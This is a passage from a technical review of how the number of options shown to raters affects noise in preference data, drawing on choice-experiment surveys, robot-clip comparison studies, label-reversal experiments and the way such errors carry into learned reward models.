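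In *The Effects of the Number of Alternatives in Choice Experiment Questions*, Weng, Morrison and colleagues (2017) looked for signs of both matching and load. They asked people in New South Wales, Australia, about plans to restore the Macquarie Marshes, a wetland. The plans differed in cost to households and in effects on the area of the marshes, waterbird breeding, endangered species and farm jobs. The researchers randomly assigned 1,827 people to see one, two or three plans alongside the status quo, so K was 2, 3 or 4. Each person answered eight questions.

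| | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 609 | 622 | 596 |
| Found it hard to pick an option | 12% | 17% | 16% |
| Found the information confusing | 11% | 15% | 16% |
| Questions in which people chose the status quo | 47% | 28% | 37% |

Reported difficulty rose from two options to three but hardly changed from three to four. Weng and colleagues see the lower share for the status quo in the larger sets as a possible sign of matching, but an extra plan would take some choices from the status quo even if people judged as before. If every plan were as attractive as the first, the standard formula would predict a status quo share of 31% with three options and 23% with four. The observed share with three options was 28%, which is close to this prediction and therefore weak evidence of matching.

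The 37% for four options is much higher than predicted. People who feel overloaded may fall back on the status quo because it is familiar. People in this group also chose it more often when the attributes took many different values across the options, which supports this explanation. However, the group may have seen less attractive plans, since its questions differed in more than the extra option.

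Weng and colleagues could not tell whether β itself had changed, because their model allowed tastes to differ between people and could not separate those differences from noise. The model also fitted the choices less well as the number of options, K, grew. They took this as a sign of complexity, but fit would worsen anyway because a choice from a larger set is harder to predict.

Matching helps raters less when they compare clips of a robot because, unlike survey participants, they aren't looking for something they want. A rater can say that slow hopping is better than falling over without being satisfied by either. Most raters also have no status quo option. Extra clips still add to the rater's load, so the initial rise in β may be smaller or absent for trajectories.

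### Noise that leaves trade-offs unchanged

Caussade and colleagues found that the design of their survey affected β but had no systematic effect on willingness to pay, the amount of money people would give up for an improvement. If V falls by w_t for each extra minute and by w_c for each extra dollar, people's willingness to pay to save a minute is

$$\text{WTP}=\frac{\beta w_t}{\beta w_c}=\frac{w_t}{w_c}$$

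β appears in both parts of the fraction and cancels out. For the commuters above, a minute is worth 20 cents whether they see two routes or five. The noisier choices only make this figure harder to estimate precisely.

The same reasoning applies to a reward that is a weighted sum of features. Suppose a robot's reward gives speed twice the weight of steadiness. If raters who see four clips have half the usual β, a model that assumes the usual β will estimate both weights at half their true size. Speed will still have twice the weight of steadiness, so the estimated reward will rank trajectories in the same order.

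This protection depends on the noise affecting every feature equally. Raters who stop looking at steadiness when they see four clips will change the ratio, and more data will not correct it. Fitting the same β to small and large sets together can also distort the estimated ratio. Swait and Adamowicz point out that unequal noise in a logit model can bias the estimated weights and make them less precise.

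The evidence from other surveys is mixed. Weng and colleagues compared groups who saw different numbers of options and found no significant effect on willingness to pay. Meyerhoff and colleagues found no significant difference in willingness to pay between models that did and did not allow the noise to vary with the design. Chung and colleagues, however, found that the number of options could change willingness to pay. Contu describes a study by Rose and colleagues in which adding options raised the estimated value of travel time in Australia and Taiwan but lowered it in Chile, which differences in noise alone can't explain.

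### Noise in the lower ranks

A ranking contains several picks, and β may change between them. Contu cites a 1994 study by Bradley and Daly, who estimated a separate scale factor for each rank. It fell from the first choice downwards, so people's lower rankings were noisier than their top choices. The Plackett–Luce formula can allow for this by giving each pick its own β:

$$P(\xi_1 \succ \dots \succ \xi_K)=\prod_{j=1}^{K-1}\frac{e^{\beta_j R(\xi_j)}}{\sum_{i=j}^{K} e^{\beta_j R(\xi_i)}}$$

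Suppose β falls from 1 for the first pick to 0.7 for the second and 0.5 for the third, instead of staying at 1. The chance of ranking four evenly spaced clips correctly then drops from 31% to 23%, although the rater identifies the best clip just as often.

The number of remaining options cannot explain why the lower ranks are noisier, because it falls with each pick, which alone would usually make the last pick the easiest. People may lose concentration as they work down the list, or see little reason to distinguish between options they have already rejected. They may also build the ranking in another order, for example by finding the best and worst before sorting the middle.

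When a program splits a ranking into equally weighted pairs, a careless judgement between the third and fourth clips counts as much as a careful one between the first and second. To account for these noisier picks, the program could estimate a separate β for each rank or use only the top of the ranking. A best-of-K choice avoids the problem because the rater never orders the remaining clips.

Noise can also change over a series of questions. In a separate set of choices, Bradley and Daly found signs of fatigue from about the fifth question. Other researchers found that people became more consistent with practice, and several found no effect. Contu concludes that where the number of questions matters, its effect is generally small. Replacing many pairs with fewer, larger comparisons may therefore bring little benefit from reduced fatigue.

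### Working memory and the limit of seven

Zhu and colleagues restrict their mathematical analysis to rankings of a small number of options (K), on the grounds that people can store and process only a limited amount of information. They cite a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller and a recommendation by Saaty and Ozdemir (2003) to compare no more than seven options. Zhu and colleagues did not test the limit themselves.

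Miller observed that people can hold about seven chunks of information in immediate memory. A chunk is whatever a person remembers as a single unit. As *The Keyhole Effect* (2026) explains, a chess master sees familiar groups of pieces instead of 32 separate ones, so each group is one chunk. The same paper describes later work by Nelson Cowan, who put the limit closer to four when people cannot rehearse the material or draw on long-term memory.

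Neither number directly sets a maximum K. One clip may take up several chunks if the rater has to remember its speed, balance and final position, though an experienced rater might remember all of that as a single chunk, "fast but wobbly". Raters can also reduce the load by remembering only the best clip so far and comparing each new one with it. This works for a best-of-K choice of any size, although it takes K − 1 comparisons and an early mistake can eliminate the best clip. A full ranking requires the rater to remember more or watch clips again.

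The memory limit also does not explain the turning points in the surveys. People who read options from a page can look back at them, and their choices were most consistent with three or five options, not seven. Seven may be a reasonable upper bound, but people may still judge six options less well than two.

### From tables of products to videos of behaviour

In the surveys that Swait and Adamowicz analysed, participants saw the options side by side in a printed table, with a column for each option and a row for each attribute. They also received a glossary and a worked example. They could compare prices by reading across a row and did not have to remember anything.

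Unlike a survey respondent, a rater who watches videos has to work out the attributes, such as whether one robot moves 20% faster or sways twice as much. If the clips play one after another, the rater must also remember the first while watching the fourth. Both demands make each extra option harder to assess, so β may start to fall at a smaller K than it does in surveys. Playing the clips side by side on a loop would help with memory, but the rater can still watch only one closely at a time.

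Other differences make videos easier to judge than survey options. Clips of a robot that hops, stands still or falls over may differ in one obvious way, whereas survey designers often build in trade-offs. Caussade and colleagues found that the number of attributes affected β more than the number of options did. If the same holds for videos, four clips that differ only in speed could be easier to judge than two that differ in speed, balance and energy use.

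Survey participants also differ from raters in that they usually choose what they want for themselves, so two people can disagree without either making a mistake. Raters often follow a shared instruction, such as choosing the robot that hops forward fastest, so a researcher can check their choices against a true answer. Weng and colleagues note that people in surveys about public projects may also vote tactically when there are more than two options. They might abandon a favourite plan that seems unlikely to win, which would appear in a model as noise or as a different preference. Raters comparing clips normally have no reason to vote tactically.

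## Evidence from people comparing the behaviour of robots and other AI systems

A search of research preprints found no experiment that measured the same raters' errors or agreement on queries of two, three and four trajectories. In the closest design, Martín-Urcelay and colleagues varied the number of words in a query, rather than the number of trajectories, and timed people's answers. Studies with trajectories have usually kept the query size fixed. Two studies compared pairs with groups, but other things changed along with the number of trajectories.

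### How consistent people are with pairs

People contradict themselves even when they compare only two clips. *FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens with videos of a simulated robot arm that picks up a can and puts it in a bin. Each of 42 people judged 105 different pairs, and judged ten of them twice.

Half of the participants saw the two videos side by side with few other aids, and they gave the same answer to 79% of the repeated pairs. The other half also had buttons that jumped to moments such as a collision, and charts that showed how unusual a movement was. Their system showed varied behaviour early on and suggested a break after an inconsistent answer. This group gave the same answer to 89% of the repeated pairs, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.005).

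These figures understate how reliable a single answer is, because a slip on either showing breaks the agreement. Suppose that all pairs are equally hard, that nobody declares a tie, and that a rater gives their usual answer with probability p. The chance that two answers match is then

$$p^2+(1-p)^2$$

Agreement of 79% corresponds to p = 88%, and agreement of 89% corresponds to p = 94%. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the aids had the same effect as raising β by about 40%. Some of this effect may be participants becoming more consistent without becoming more accurate, if they just followed the highlighted collisions.

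Changing the interface therefore changed agreement by ten percentage points while K stayed at two. If a researcher gives raters both a new interface and more clips, either change could cause a difference of that size.

Participants' ratings of their confidence and mental load did not reveal the gap in consistency. On seven-point scales, average confidence was 4.8 with the plain interface and 5.3 with the aids, and average mental load was 3.3 and 3.0 respectively. Neither difference was significant.

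Before they built the system, Lyu and colleagues interviewed 12 other people who had each judged 36 pairs. One had failed to notice the can bumping the table. Another had decided that the robot must not knock a can over because it would then be unable to grab it, but changed their mind after watching it grab a fallen can. Several could not say whether a movement was long or short because they did not know what range to expect.

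These difficulties could make larger queries worse or better. A rater with four clips has more details to miss, but also sees more of the range of behaviour at once and might settle on stable criteria sooner. The study used only pairs, so it does not show which effect is stronger.

People are also inconsistent about written answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of AI replies, then judged some of them again three days later. They favoured the same reply in 68% of the 75 repeated comparisons. They were more consistent when they had first called one reply much better (74%) than when they had called it slightly better (59%), as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. The overall figure is lower than for the robot videos, but the two aren't directly comparable because Lyu and colleagues repeated the video pairs within a single session.

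### Rankings of three and six options

Several researchers have asked people to rank more than two behaviours without also asking them to compare pairs. In *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (2024), participants ranked movements in sets of three, for one robot that handed over an object and another that made gestures. The experiment compared three methods of choosing the sets. Because every set had three movements, the experiment cannot show whether three are harder to judge than two.

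Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, asked for much longer rankings. Participants saw six clips on one screen and clicked on them in order from best to worst. They could undo a click or restart all the videos together. There were two tasks:

- In a simulated moon lander, 24 people each ranked 40 sets. Before each set, the instruction was either to land softly or to stay in the air as long as possible, chosen at random.
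- In videos of a real robot putting a banana on one of three shelves, 26 people worked in groups of two, and each group ranked 40 sets between them. The top shelf usually held cooked meals, the middle one was full of fruit that might fall, and the bottom one held toys. The researchers told participants that there was no correct choice.

The researchers wanted to recover two different preferences from one mixed set of answers. Pairs alone cannot guarantee this, so they used six clips. They fitted a reward to 15 rankings and checked how well it predicted ten others. When the system chose informative sets instead of random ones, it needed about 35% fewer rankings for the lander and 10% fewer for the robot to predict equally well.

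Myers and colleagues did not measure rater error. Their prediction score falls both when people rank carelessly and when the fitted reward is wrong, so it does not give an error rate. The banana task had no true order to check the rankings against. The study shows that people can complete 40 rankings of six clips, but not how carefully they ranked the lower places, where the survey evidence suggests that choices become noisier.

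Agreement between people can also be low for a ranking of three. In *Is ChatGPT a Better Explainer than My Professor?* (2024), three annotators each ranked three written explanations in 104 tasks. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, written τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If there are no ties, the share of pairs that two people put in the same order is

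$$\frac{1+\tau}{2}$$

The rankings from two of the annotators had a τ of 0.42, so they ordered 71% of pairs the same way. The figure for all three annotators was 0.167. If that is an average of the same measure, it corresponds to 58% of pairs, slightly above the 50% expected from random rankings. But the annotators may have liked different explanations, and they might have disagreed just as often if they had compared only two at a time.

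### Ten experts compare pairs with groups

Kompatscher and colleagues had ten people use two interfaces, one for comparing pairs and one for comparing groups. All ten used reinforcement learning in their work and had at least a year's experience with it. Each trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, once with each interface, and the order varied between participants. The robot was supposed to move to the right, with height as a tiebreaker.

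After half an hour of practice, participants gave feedback in seven three-minute rounds with each interface. Between rounds, the system retrained the robot and produced new clips. The group interface showed all the clips in a circular chart that placed similar ones together. Participants selected two groups, removed or moved any clips that did not fit, and said which group was better. The researchers asked them to follow the system's suggestions two-thirds of the time and to find their own comparisons the rest of the time.

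| | Pairs | Interactive groups |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among recorded preferences | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Preferences recorded in 21 minutes | – | 86.7% more than with pairs |
| Average true reward of the trained robot | 648 | 1,043 |
| Sessions with the better policy | – | 7 of 10 |

The results favour groups, but the study had only ten people, and Kompatscher and colleagues do not claim that the difference in reward is statistically significant. If the two interfaces were equally good, a split of seven to three or wider would occur by chance about a third of the time. The paper reports no significance test for the error rates.

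The "preferences" in the table are also counted differently for the two interfaces. Each answer about a pair counts as one preference, while the program generates several preferences from each answer about groups. If the larger group in each comparison had two clips on average, 86.7% more preferences would mean about 7% fewer answers. For the same reason, the 1,032 preferences the researchers used to teach Hopper a double backflip in 34 minutes aren't directly comparable to the 900 comparisons Christiano and colleagues used to teach a single backflip, which were all separate answers.

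The error rates count generated pairs too, including any that misrepresent the participant's view of the two clips. One wrong answer about two groups could also produce several wrong pairs. The 10.8% is therefore not the share of group comparisons that people got wrong.

Some of the apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements with the simulator's reward, which Kompatscher and colleagues used to check preferences. In another robot study, *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips, and in some cases most of them preferred the one with the lower reward. A movement that scores well can look clumsy to a viewer. The clear instruction given to the Hopper participants should have reduced this problem, but would not have removed it if the simulator's reward also depended on things the instruction didn't cover.

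Participants rated groups as more efficient and more useful, but pairs as easier to use. The participant whose robot scored highest described comparing pairs as "less cognitively demanding". People therefore seem to have found the group interface harder, even though they made slightly fewer errors with it. Part of the effort came from exploring the chart rather than judging the clips.

### Why fewer errors with groups do not make larger comparisons easier

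A comparison of two groups is a choice between two options, so someone who guesses is right half the time however many clips the groups contain. The Hopper participants never had to pick the best clip in a group or rank the clips within it, which are the tasks that become longer as the number of options, K, rises.

The clips within each group were also similar by design. Comparing four clips of the robot falling with four of it hopping may be little harder than comparing one of each, because a participant could reach the right answer after watching one clip from each side. Participants could also delete any clip that made a group difficult to classify.

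Participants also found about a third of their group comparisons themselves, so they could look for clear contrasts. The system chose every pair, favouring those on which several versions of the fitted reward disagreed. Such pairs are often hard to judge, so part of the difference in error rates may come from the choice of clips.

Finally, judging a group can cancel out random errors. Suppose that a rater estimates the reward of every clip separately, with the errors that underlie the standard choice formula, and then compares the averages of two groups of m clips. The error in the difference between the averages has a variance of

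$$\frac{\pi^2}{3\beta^2 m}$$

With four clips per group, this variance is a quarter of what it is when the rater compares two single clips, which has about the same effect as doubling β. If every clip in one group is worth one unit more than every clip in the other and β is 1, the rater picks the better group 73% of the time with one clip per group, 79% with two and 87% with four.

The rater in this example judges each clip no better than before. If the extra clips were so distracting that β fell by half, the rater would still choose the better of two groups of four about 72% of the time. The error rate can therefore barely change even when the rater becomes much less consistent on each clip.

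Averaging helps less when the errors are related. A rater who fails to notice that hopping fast makes the robot wobble will make the same mistake about every fast clip in the group.

### Group comparisons in a simulation

Kompatscher and colleagues also compared pairs and groups with simulated raters, which let them control the number of preferences. They ran each method five times on each of six tasks. One simulated rater compared pairs. Another compared groups that the system chose, with at most eight clips in each group because the researchers thought more would be difficult for people. A third chose its own groups to cover the range from poor to good behaviour.

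When each rater could produce as many preferences as the method allowed, both group methods led to better robots on average than pairs did. Rewards were 41% higher when the system chose the groups, though this difference was not significant (p = 0.11), and 69% higher when the rater chose them (p = 0.009). But the group methods had also supplied more training pairs, so the researchers reran the simulation with the same number of preferences for each method.

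| Simulated rater | Average preferences without a limit | Average score with equal numbers of preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 400 | 0.58 |
| Groups chosen by the system | 1,209 | −0.003 |
| Groups chosen by the rater | 690 | 0.92 |

The scores are rewards on a common scale across the six tasks, where higher is better. With equal numbers of preferences, groups chosen by the system did significantly worse than pairs (p = 0.035). Their earlier advantage had come from having more training pairs, each of which was less useful than a direct comparison. Groups chosen by the rater still scored higher than pairs, but the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.08).

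Without a limit, each comparison of system-chosen groups produced about three pairs, so 400 preferences would come from roughly 130 answers instead of 400. The simulation shows that a generated pair is less useful than a directly compared one, but it does not show that an answer about groups is less useful than an answer about a pair.

The result for groups chosen by the rater is probably optimistic, because that simulated rater selected groups by their true average rewards, which a person could only estimate by looking. Simulated raters also skipped comparisons in which the two groups' rewards overlapped too much, which removed many of the hardest cases.

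The simulated group raters made slightly fewer errors than the pairwise rater, which Kompatscher and colleagues attribute to averaging. Their model gave raters the same kind of noise for each clip whatever the size of the group, so it could not show whether people become less consistent when they have more clips to watch.

### Groups of trajectories from a household robot

*Promptable Behaviors* also compares pairs with groups, using a robot that searches simulated houses for an object. The robot can weight five goals differently: saving time, taking a short path, exploring the house, inspecting objects and staying safe. Raters had a scenario in mind, such as finding something at midnight without waking a child, and their answers determined the weights.

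The researchers kept the total number of trajectories at 100 and varied how they divided them. People then judged the resulting behaviour by reading a scenario and comparing two trajectories, one produced with the weights for that scenario and the other with the weights for a different scenario. The win rate is how often they preferred the matching trajectory, so random choice would give 0.5.

| Format | Answers used | Win rate | Similarity to experts' weights |
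|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 50 | 0.552 | 0.358 |
| Two trajectories per group | 25 | 0.650 | 0.935 |
| Five trajectories per group | 10 | 0.588 | 0.862 |

The last column gives the cosine similarity between the learned weights and weights that human experts had chosen for the scenario. The similarity is 1 when both sets have the same proportions.

The paper describes groups of two as 17.8% more effective than pairs. This is the relative increase in win rate from 0.552 to 0.650, a difference of 9.8 percentage points. Win rate measures how well the final behaviour suited the scenario. The experiment did not measure rater accuracy, so the 17.8% does not show that raters made fewer errors.

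The fitting method also differed between the two formats. With pairs, the program found the weights that made the answers most probable. With groups, it also used each answer to rule out part of the range of possible weights. The fitting method seems to have suited pairs badly at first, because similarity was 0.369 after ten answers and 0.358 after 50, though it reached 0.897 after 500. A better way of fitting pairs might have narrowed the gap without changing what people saw.

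Groups of five did worse than groups of two, but we can't tell from this experiment whether that was because the rater was less accurate when comparing ten trajectories at once or because there were fewer answers. The larger groups used only ten answers instead of 25, so the program got at most 10 bits of information rather than 25.

*Promptable Behaviors* also gives a theoretical argument that comparing groups of trajectories reduces errors. In its model, a rater compares the trajectories of two groups in matched pairs and prefers a group only if it wins more than a certain share of the pairs, such as two-thirds. According to the proof, the chance of preferring the wrong group is below 5% when each group has five trajectories.

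That figure leaves out how often the rater reaches no decision. In the hardest case the proof covers, the rater gets each matched pair wrong 33% of the time. With five pairs and a two-thirds threshold, a group has to win at least four pairs to be preferred. The rater then prefers the right group 46% of the time, the wrong one 4.5% of the time, and neither in the remaining 49%. About 9% of the preferences are therefore wrong. This is far lower than 33% because the method combines five judgements and discards unclear results, though the rater is no more accurate on any one pair.

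### AI systems as raters

Researchers could run the missing experiment more cheaply with language models as raters. They could ask a model to compare two answers, then add a third and a fourth, and repeat this thousands of times in shuffled order without tiring human raters.

Tripathi and colleagues tested how a third answer affects Llama 3 models, but every list in their experiment had three answers, so it does not fill this gap.

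Results from language models may not apply to people watching videos. People have to remember earlier clips while they watch later ones, but a language model receives all the answers as one text and can refer back to any of them as it judges. Vision-language models, which process images as well as text, could judge the same clips as people but might overlook different details.

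## How rating errors pass into the learned reward

A rater's mistake does harm only if its effect on the fitted reward changes what the robot does. Some errors shrink every fitted reward difference but leave the best behaviour the same, while others make the wrong behaviour look best however many answers the researcher collects. If larger queries lower β, the harm therefore depends on whether the extra noise affects all comparisons equally.

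### Noise that only shrinks the reward

Suppose clip A is worth one unit of reward more than clip B. Raters choose with β = 0.8, but the program assumes that β is 1. The raters prefer A 69% of the time, whereas the program would expect 73% from a gap of one unit. It looks for the gap that would produce 69% at β = 1, and finds 0.8. With enough answers,

$$\text{learned gap}=\frac{\beta_{\text{true}}}{\beta_{\text{assumed}}}\times\text{true gap}$$

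Every gap between rewards shrinks by the same factor, so clips worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 get learned rewards of 2.4, 1.6, 0.8 and 0. As with willingness to pay in the surveys, the trade-offs stay the same, and so does the best behaviour.

The size of the reward does matter when training weighs it against something else. Language models usually train with a penalty for straying from their starting point. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give the policy that ideal training would produce:

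$$\pi^*(y)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\lambda}$$

Here π_ref(y) is the probability that the starting model gives response y, R(y) is the learned reward, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Shrinking every reward to 0.8 of its size has the same effect as raising λ by 25%, so the model changes less than its designers intended. They can correct this by lowering λ. Similarly, if a robot combines a learned reward with a hand-written energy cost, shrinking the reward makes the energy cost count for too much.

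### The extra answers that noise requires

Noisier raters also make each gap harder to measure. If n raters compare A with B and a share p of them prefer A, the standard error of the estimated gap, in true units of reward, is about

$$\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

When the two clips are nearly equal, p is close to one half and the standard error is 2/(β√n). The number of answers needed to reach a given standard error is therefore proportional to 1/β². A standard error of 0.2 requires 100 answers at β = 1, 156 at β = 0.8 and 400 at β = 0.5.

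The same factor appears in *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which estimates a separate β for every rater. When clips are close in reward, its fit weights each comparison in proportion to the rater's β², so an answer from someone with β = 0.5 counts a quarter as much as one from someone with β = 1. Better statistical methods can't remove the need for more answers, either. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that even the best method's squared error falls only in inverse proportion to the number of answers.

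The 1/β² rule applies to small gaps. When β falls from 1 to 0.8, the number of answers needed rises by only 17% for a gap of two units and falls by 7% for a gap of three. A rater who is almost always right shows which clip is better but little about how much better it is. The program can estimate that difference from occasional mistakes, provided it has the value of β.

### What happens when researchers reverse labels

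Several recent experiments reverse a known share of the answers and measure the effect. These reversals differ from a lower β because they affect easy comparisons as often as hard ones. If 10% of answers are reversed, a program that assumes β = 1 learns a gap of one unit as 0.78 and a gap of three units as 1.83. The order of the options stays the same, but large gaps shrink proportionally more than small ones.

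Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed some of the labels in a public dataset of 160,800 pairs of AI replies and trained two reward models of different sizes on the result. The average reward gap between preferred and rejected replies halved at 16% reversed labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, small gaps should halve at 25%. At 10% reversed labels, the share of test pairs that the models ordered correctly fell by only 0.9 percentage points, so a researcher who checks only this accuracy could miss a large drop in the reward gap.

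*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the starting labels in the same dataset are noisy, so these thresholds are limited evidence about human error.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) also found a gradual decline. Its reward model scored 0.843 on RewardBench, a test of whether a model gives the better answer a higher score. Replacing a quarter of the training labels with random ones lowered this to 0.804, and replacing half lowered it to 0.757. A random label is sometimes right, so replacing labels at random adds fewer errors than reversing the same share.

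A small loss of accuracy can still lead to much worse behaviour. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated rater to compare pairs of robot trajectories, and reversed up to 30% of its answers. It tested a standard Bradley–Terry method against one that tolerates some wrong answers. The table gives the average true reward over five runs.

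| Task and method | 0% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole, standard | 143 | 101 | 52 | 43 |
| Balancing a pole, tolerant | 138 | 137 | 131 | 111 |
| Two-legged walker, standard | 444 | 421 | 402 | 277 |
| Two-legged walker, tolerant | 459 | 441 | 447 | 417 |
| Humanoid standing up, standard | 107 | 86 | 84 | 69 |
| Humanoid standing up, tolerant | 135 | 148 | 118 | 107 |

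The effect of rating errors varies widely between tasks. With 10% of answers wrong, the standard method lost 29% of its score on the pole but only 5% on the walker. Random errors leave the order of rewards unchanged only when there are enough answers for the errors to average out, and these robots learned from limited feedback.

The tolerant method collects answers in batches of ten and keeps the reward functions that agree with most of the batch, rather than discarding every one that contradicts any answer. Xie and colleagues set the number of permitted contradictions from the true error rate, which a researcher with human raters would not know. When 20% of the answers on the walker were wrong, allowing for 30% did little harm, but allowing for none lowered performance substantially.

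### Mixing query sizes

Shrinkage becomes harmful when it affects only part of the reward. Suppose the one-legged robot can become faster or steadier, but not both. Raters judge speed by comparing two clips, A and B, with β = 1. They judge steadiness from queries of four clips that include C and D, with β = 0.8. The true gap is 1 between A and B and 1.2 between C and D, so becoming steadier is better.

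A program that assumes β = 1 for every answer learns the speed gap correctly as 1, but learns the steadiness gap as 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96. The robot therefore chooses speed and loses 0.2 units of true reward. Collecting more answers narrows the estimate around the wrong trade-off. With β = 0.8 for four clips, the choice reverses whenever the true steadiness gap is between 1 and 1.25. If β were 0.5, it would reverse for any gap between 1 and 2.

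Using queries of four throughout would have shrunk both gaps equally and left the choice unchanged. A researcher who mixes query sizes can instead estimate a separate β for each size, but only if the different sizes provide information about some of the same features. If all the information about speed comes from pairs and all the information about steadiness comes from groups of four, the researcher can't tell from the answers whether raters are noisier with four clips or steadiness matters less. Showing some of the same clips in both formats makes it possible to distinguish these explanations.

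Noise can also differ between comparisons of the same size. *CleanRM* (2026) notes that most raters would mark down a reply that breaks an explicit instruction, but that they vary more when choosing between a practical reply and an empathetic one. Training on such labels as if they were equally reliable biases the reward model. A separate β for each query size would correct only for differences in noise that come from K.

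### Estimating β for each kind of feedback

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested whether estimating β separately for each kind of feedback helps. The study covered demonstrations, pairwise comparisons and emergency stops, in which a person halts the robot partway through its path. Comparisons with different numbers of trajectories, which the study did not test, raise the same problem because one kind of answer may be noisier than another.

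Their method begins with a calibration stage. The researchers tell a person what the reward is, for example that red squares are worth more than blue ones, and ask for feedback based on it. Since the reward is known, the program can find the β that makes the person's answers most probable. It then uses this β to learn an unknown reward.

In simulations on a grid of coloured squares, a β estimated this way worked almost as well as the true one. When the simulated person was very noisy, it worked much better than assuming β = 1. Overestimating β did serious damage, but underestimating it did little.

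A program that assumes a higher β reacts more strongly to a rater's mistake. Suppose a rater picks the worse of two clips whose true rewards differ by two units. Under the true reward, a program that assumes β = 1 gives this answer a probability of 12%. At β = 5, the probability is about 1 in 22,000, so a single mistake nearly rules out the true reward. At β = 0.5, it is 27%, so the mistake is only weak evidence against the true reward. If the rater never makes a mistake, the true reward remains among the best-fitting ones whatever β the program assumes.

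This is consistent with the finding that a wrong β merely rescales the reward, because Ghosal and colleagues fixed the overall size of the reward in advance, so a wrong β could not be offset by a larger or smaller reward. The program also learned from only five answers in each test, which left little chance for later answers to correct an early mistake.

The researchers then tried the method with seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. To make demonstrating hard, the researchers had participants steer with arrow keys at six steps per second, and the robot kept sliding if they did nothing. For comparisons, participants had unlimited time and could see how long each robot had spent on each colour. The program estimated β from four of the rewards and tried to learn the fifth.

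| Feedback | Benefit of estimating β | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | Better than assuming β = 1 | 0.02 |
| Comparisons only | No significant difference | 0.34 |
| Program chooses between the two | Much better than assuming β = 1 | 0.0001 |

People answered the comparisons almost perfectly, so a better estimate of β could correct little. It helped most when the program could choose what to ask, because β then affects which questions it asks as well as how it interprets the answers. A program that overestimates people's skill at demonstrating asks for too many demonstrations. Similarly, a program that overestimates their β for groups of four would ask for too many groups of four.

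The study has 35 results from seven people, and results from the same person are likely to be related. If the test treated them as independent, the p-values are too small. The study also gives no value of β for three or four trajectories. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) still used one scheme of simulated noise for every type of feedback, and called for studies with people to find suitable values for each type.

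Estimating β can also partly compensate for errors that aren't random. Ghosal and colleagues simulated a demonstrator who was both short-sighted and too focused on the most intense moments. The robot missed 37% of the possible improvement over acting at random when it assumed β = 1, 11% when it estimated β, and 5% when it knew the exact biases. Estimating β did not help when the demonstrator was too optimistic.

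### Errors that more answers do not remove

A rater who looks at only the first two of four clips makes errors of this kind. Shuffling the clips limits the effect of these errors. In the earlier example with one good clip, the program learns a gap of 0.55 instead of 1, but it still ranks the good clip highest.

If the clips aren't shuffled, a rater who never chooses the third or fourth clip can cause the learned reward to rank worse clips above better ones. Suppose the system always shows clips from its newest policy third and fourth. The program will lower their fitted reward as far as it can, however good they are, and each new answer will look like more evidence that the robot is getting worse.

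Favouring a position works the same way in pairs. A rater might treat the clip on the left as if it were worth one extra unit. If clip A is better by one unit, this rater chooses it 88% of the time when it is on the left and 50% of the time when it is on the right. With random positions the average is 69%, and the program learns a gap of 0.8 instead of 1. The program would learn a gap of 2 if A always appeared on the left, and a gap of 0 if A always appeared on the right.

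Randomising positions turns a bias into something close to ordinary noise, which an estimated β can partly correct. Shejole and colleagues tested this with 250,249 human judgements of which of two faces looked older. They added simulated raters who answered at random, always chose the same side or deliberately gave the wrong answer, until these made up 44% of all raters. Methods that estimated each rater's reliability stayed much more accurate than the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. Without the added raters, estimating reliability raised accuracy only from 79.0% to 79.2%.

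*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies what a robot learns when it is wrong about which options a person considered. In the paper's example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they did not notice the cheaper one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets will conclude that the shopper likes paying more.

One study simulated the problem with demonstrations of routes across a grid containing lava. In one case, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and so overlooked a route that avoided the lava. The robot greatly underestimated how much the person cared about avoiding lava, and chose a considerably worse route as a result. In randomised tests, however, the median loss was zero, because the error often didn't change which route the robot chose.

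In the simulation, the largest losses arose when the person missed the best option and also considered options that the robot's model did not include. A rater who skips clips may miss the best one, but the system has a record of every clip the rater could consider. Skipping should therefore cause less harm than the worst simulated cases, though the system may still treat skipped clips as rejected.

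The choice formula can introduce a systematic error even when raters are attentive, as in the reversal Xu and colleagues produced with near-duplicates. Their simulated raters chose between answers from two language models. A reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred answer about 70% of the time. One trained on queries of four did worse than guessing and tended to score the less popular language model's answers higher, and more queries of the same kind would not have fixed this.

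Policy training can magnify even a small systematic error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider raters whose judgement shifts under stress. If a fifth of the answers come from raters who are 15 percentage points more likely than usual to prefer a certain style, overall support for that style rises from 50% to 53%. The learned reward then favours it by 0.12 units. With a penalty strength λ of 0.1, the formula for the trained policy multiplies the odds of that style by

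$$e^{0.12/0.1}=3.3$$

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured such a shift in practice. But the same calculation applies to raters who start to favour the most conspicuous movement when shown four clips.

Real datasets contain signs of systematic disagreement between raters and the task's reward. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), human answers about a simulated robot hand contradicted the reward 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in another, while guessing would give 50%. The 60% rate suggests that people were judging by a different standard from the simulator's, and more answers of that kind would teach the program their standard.

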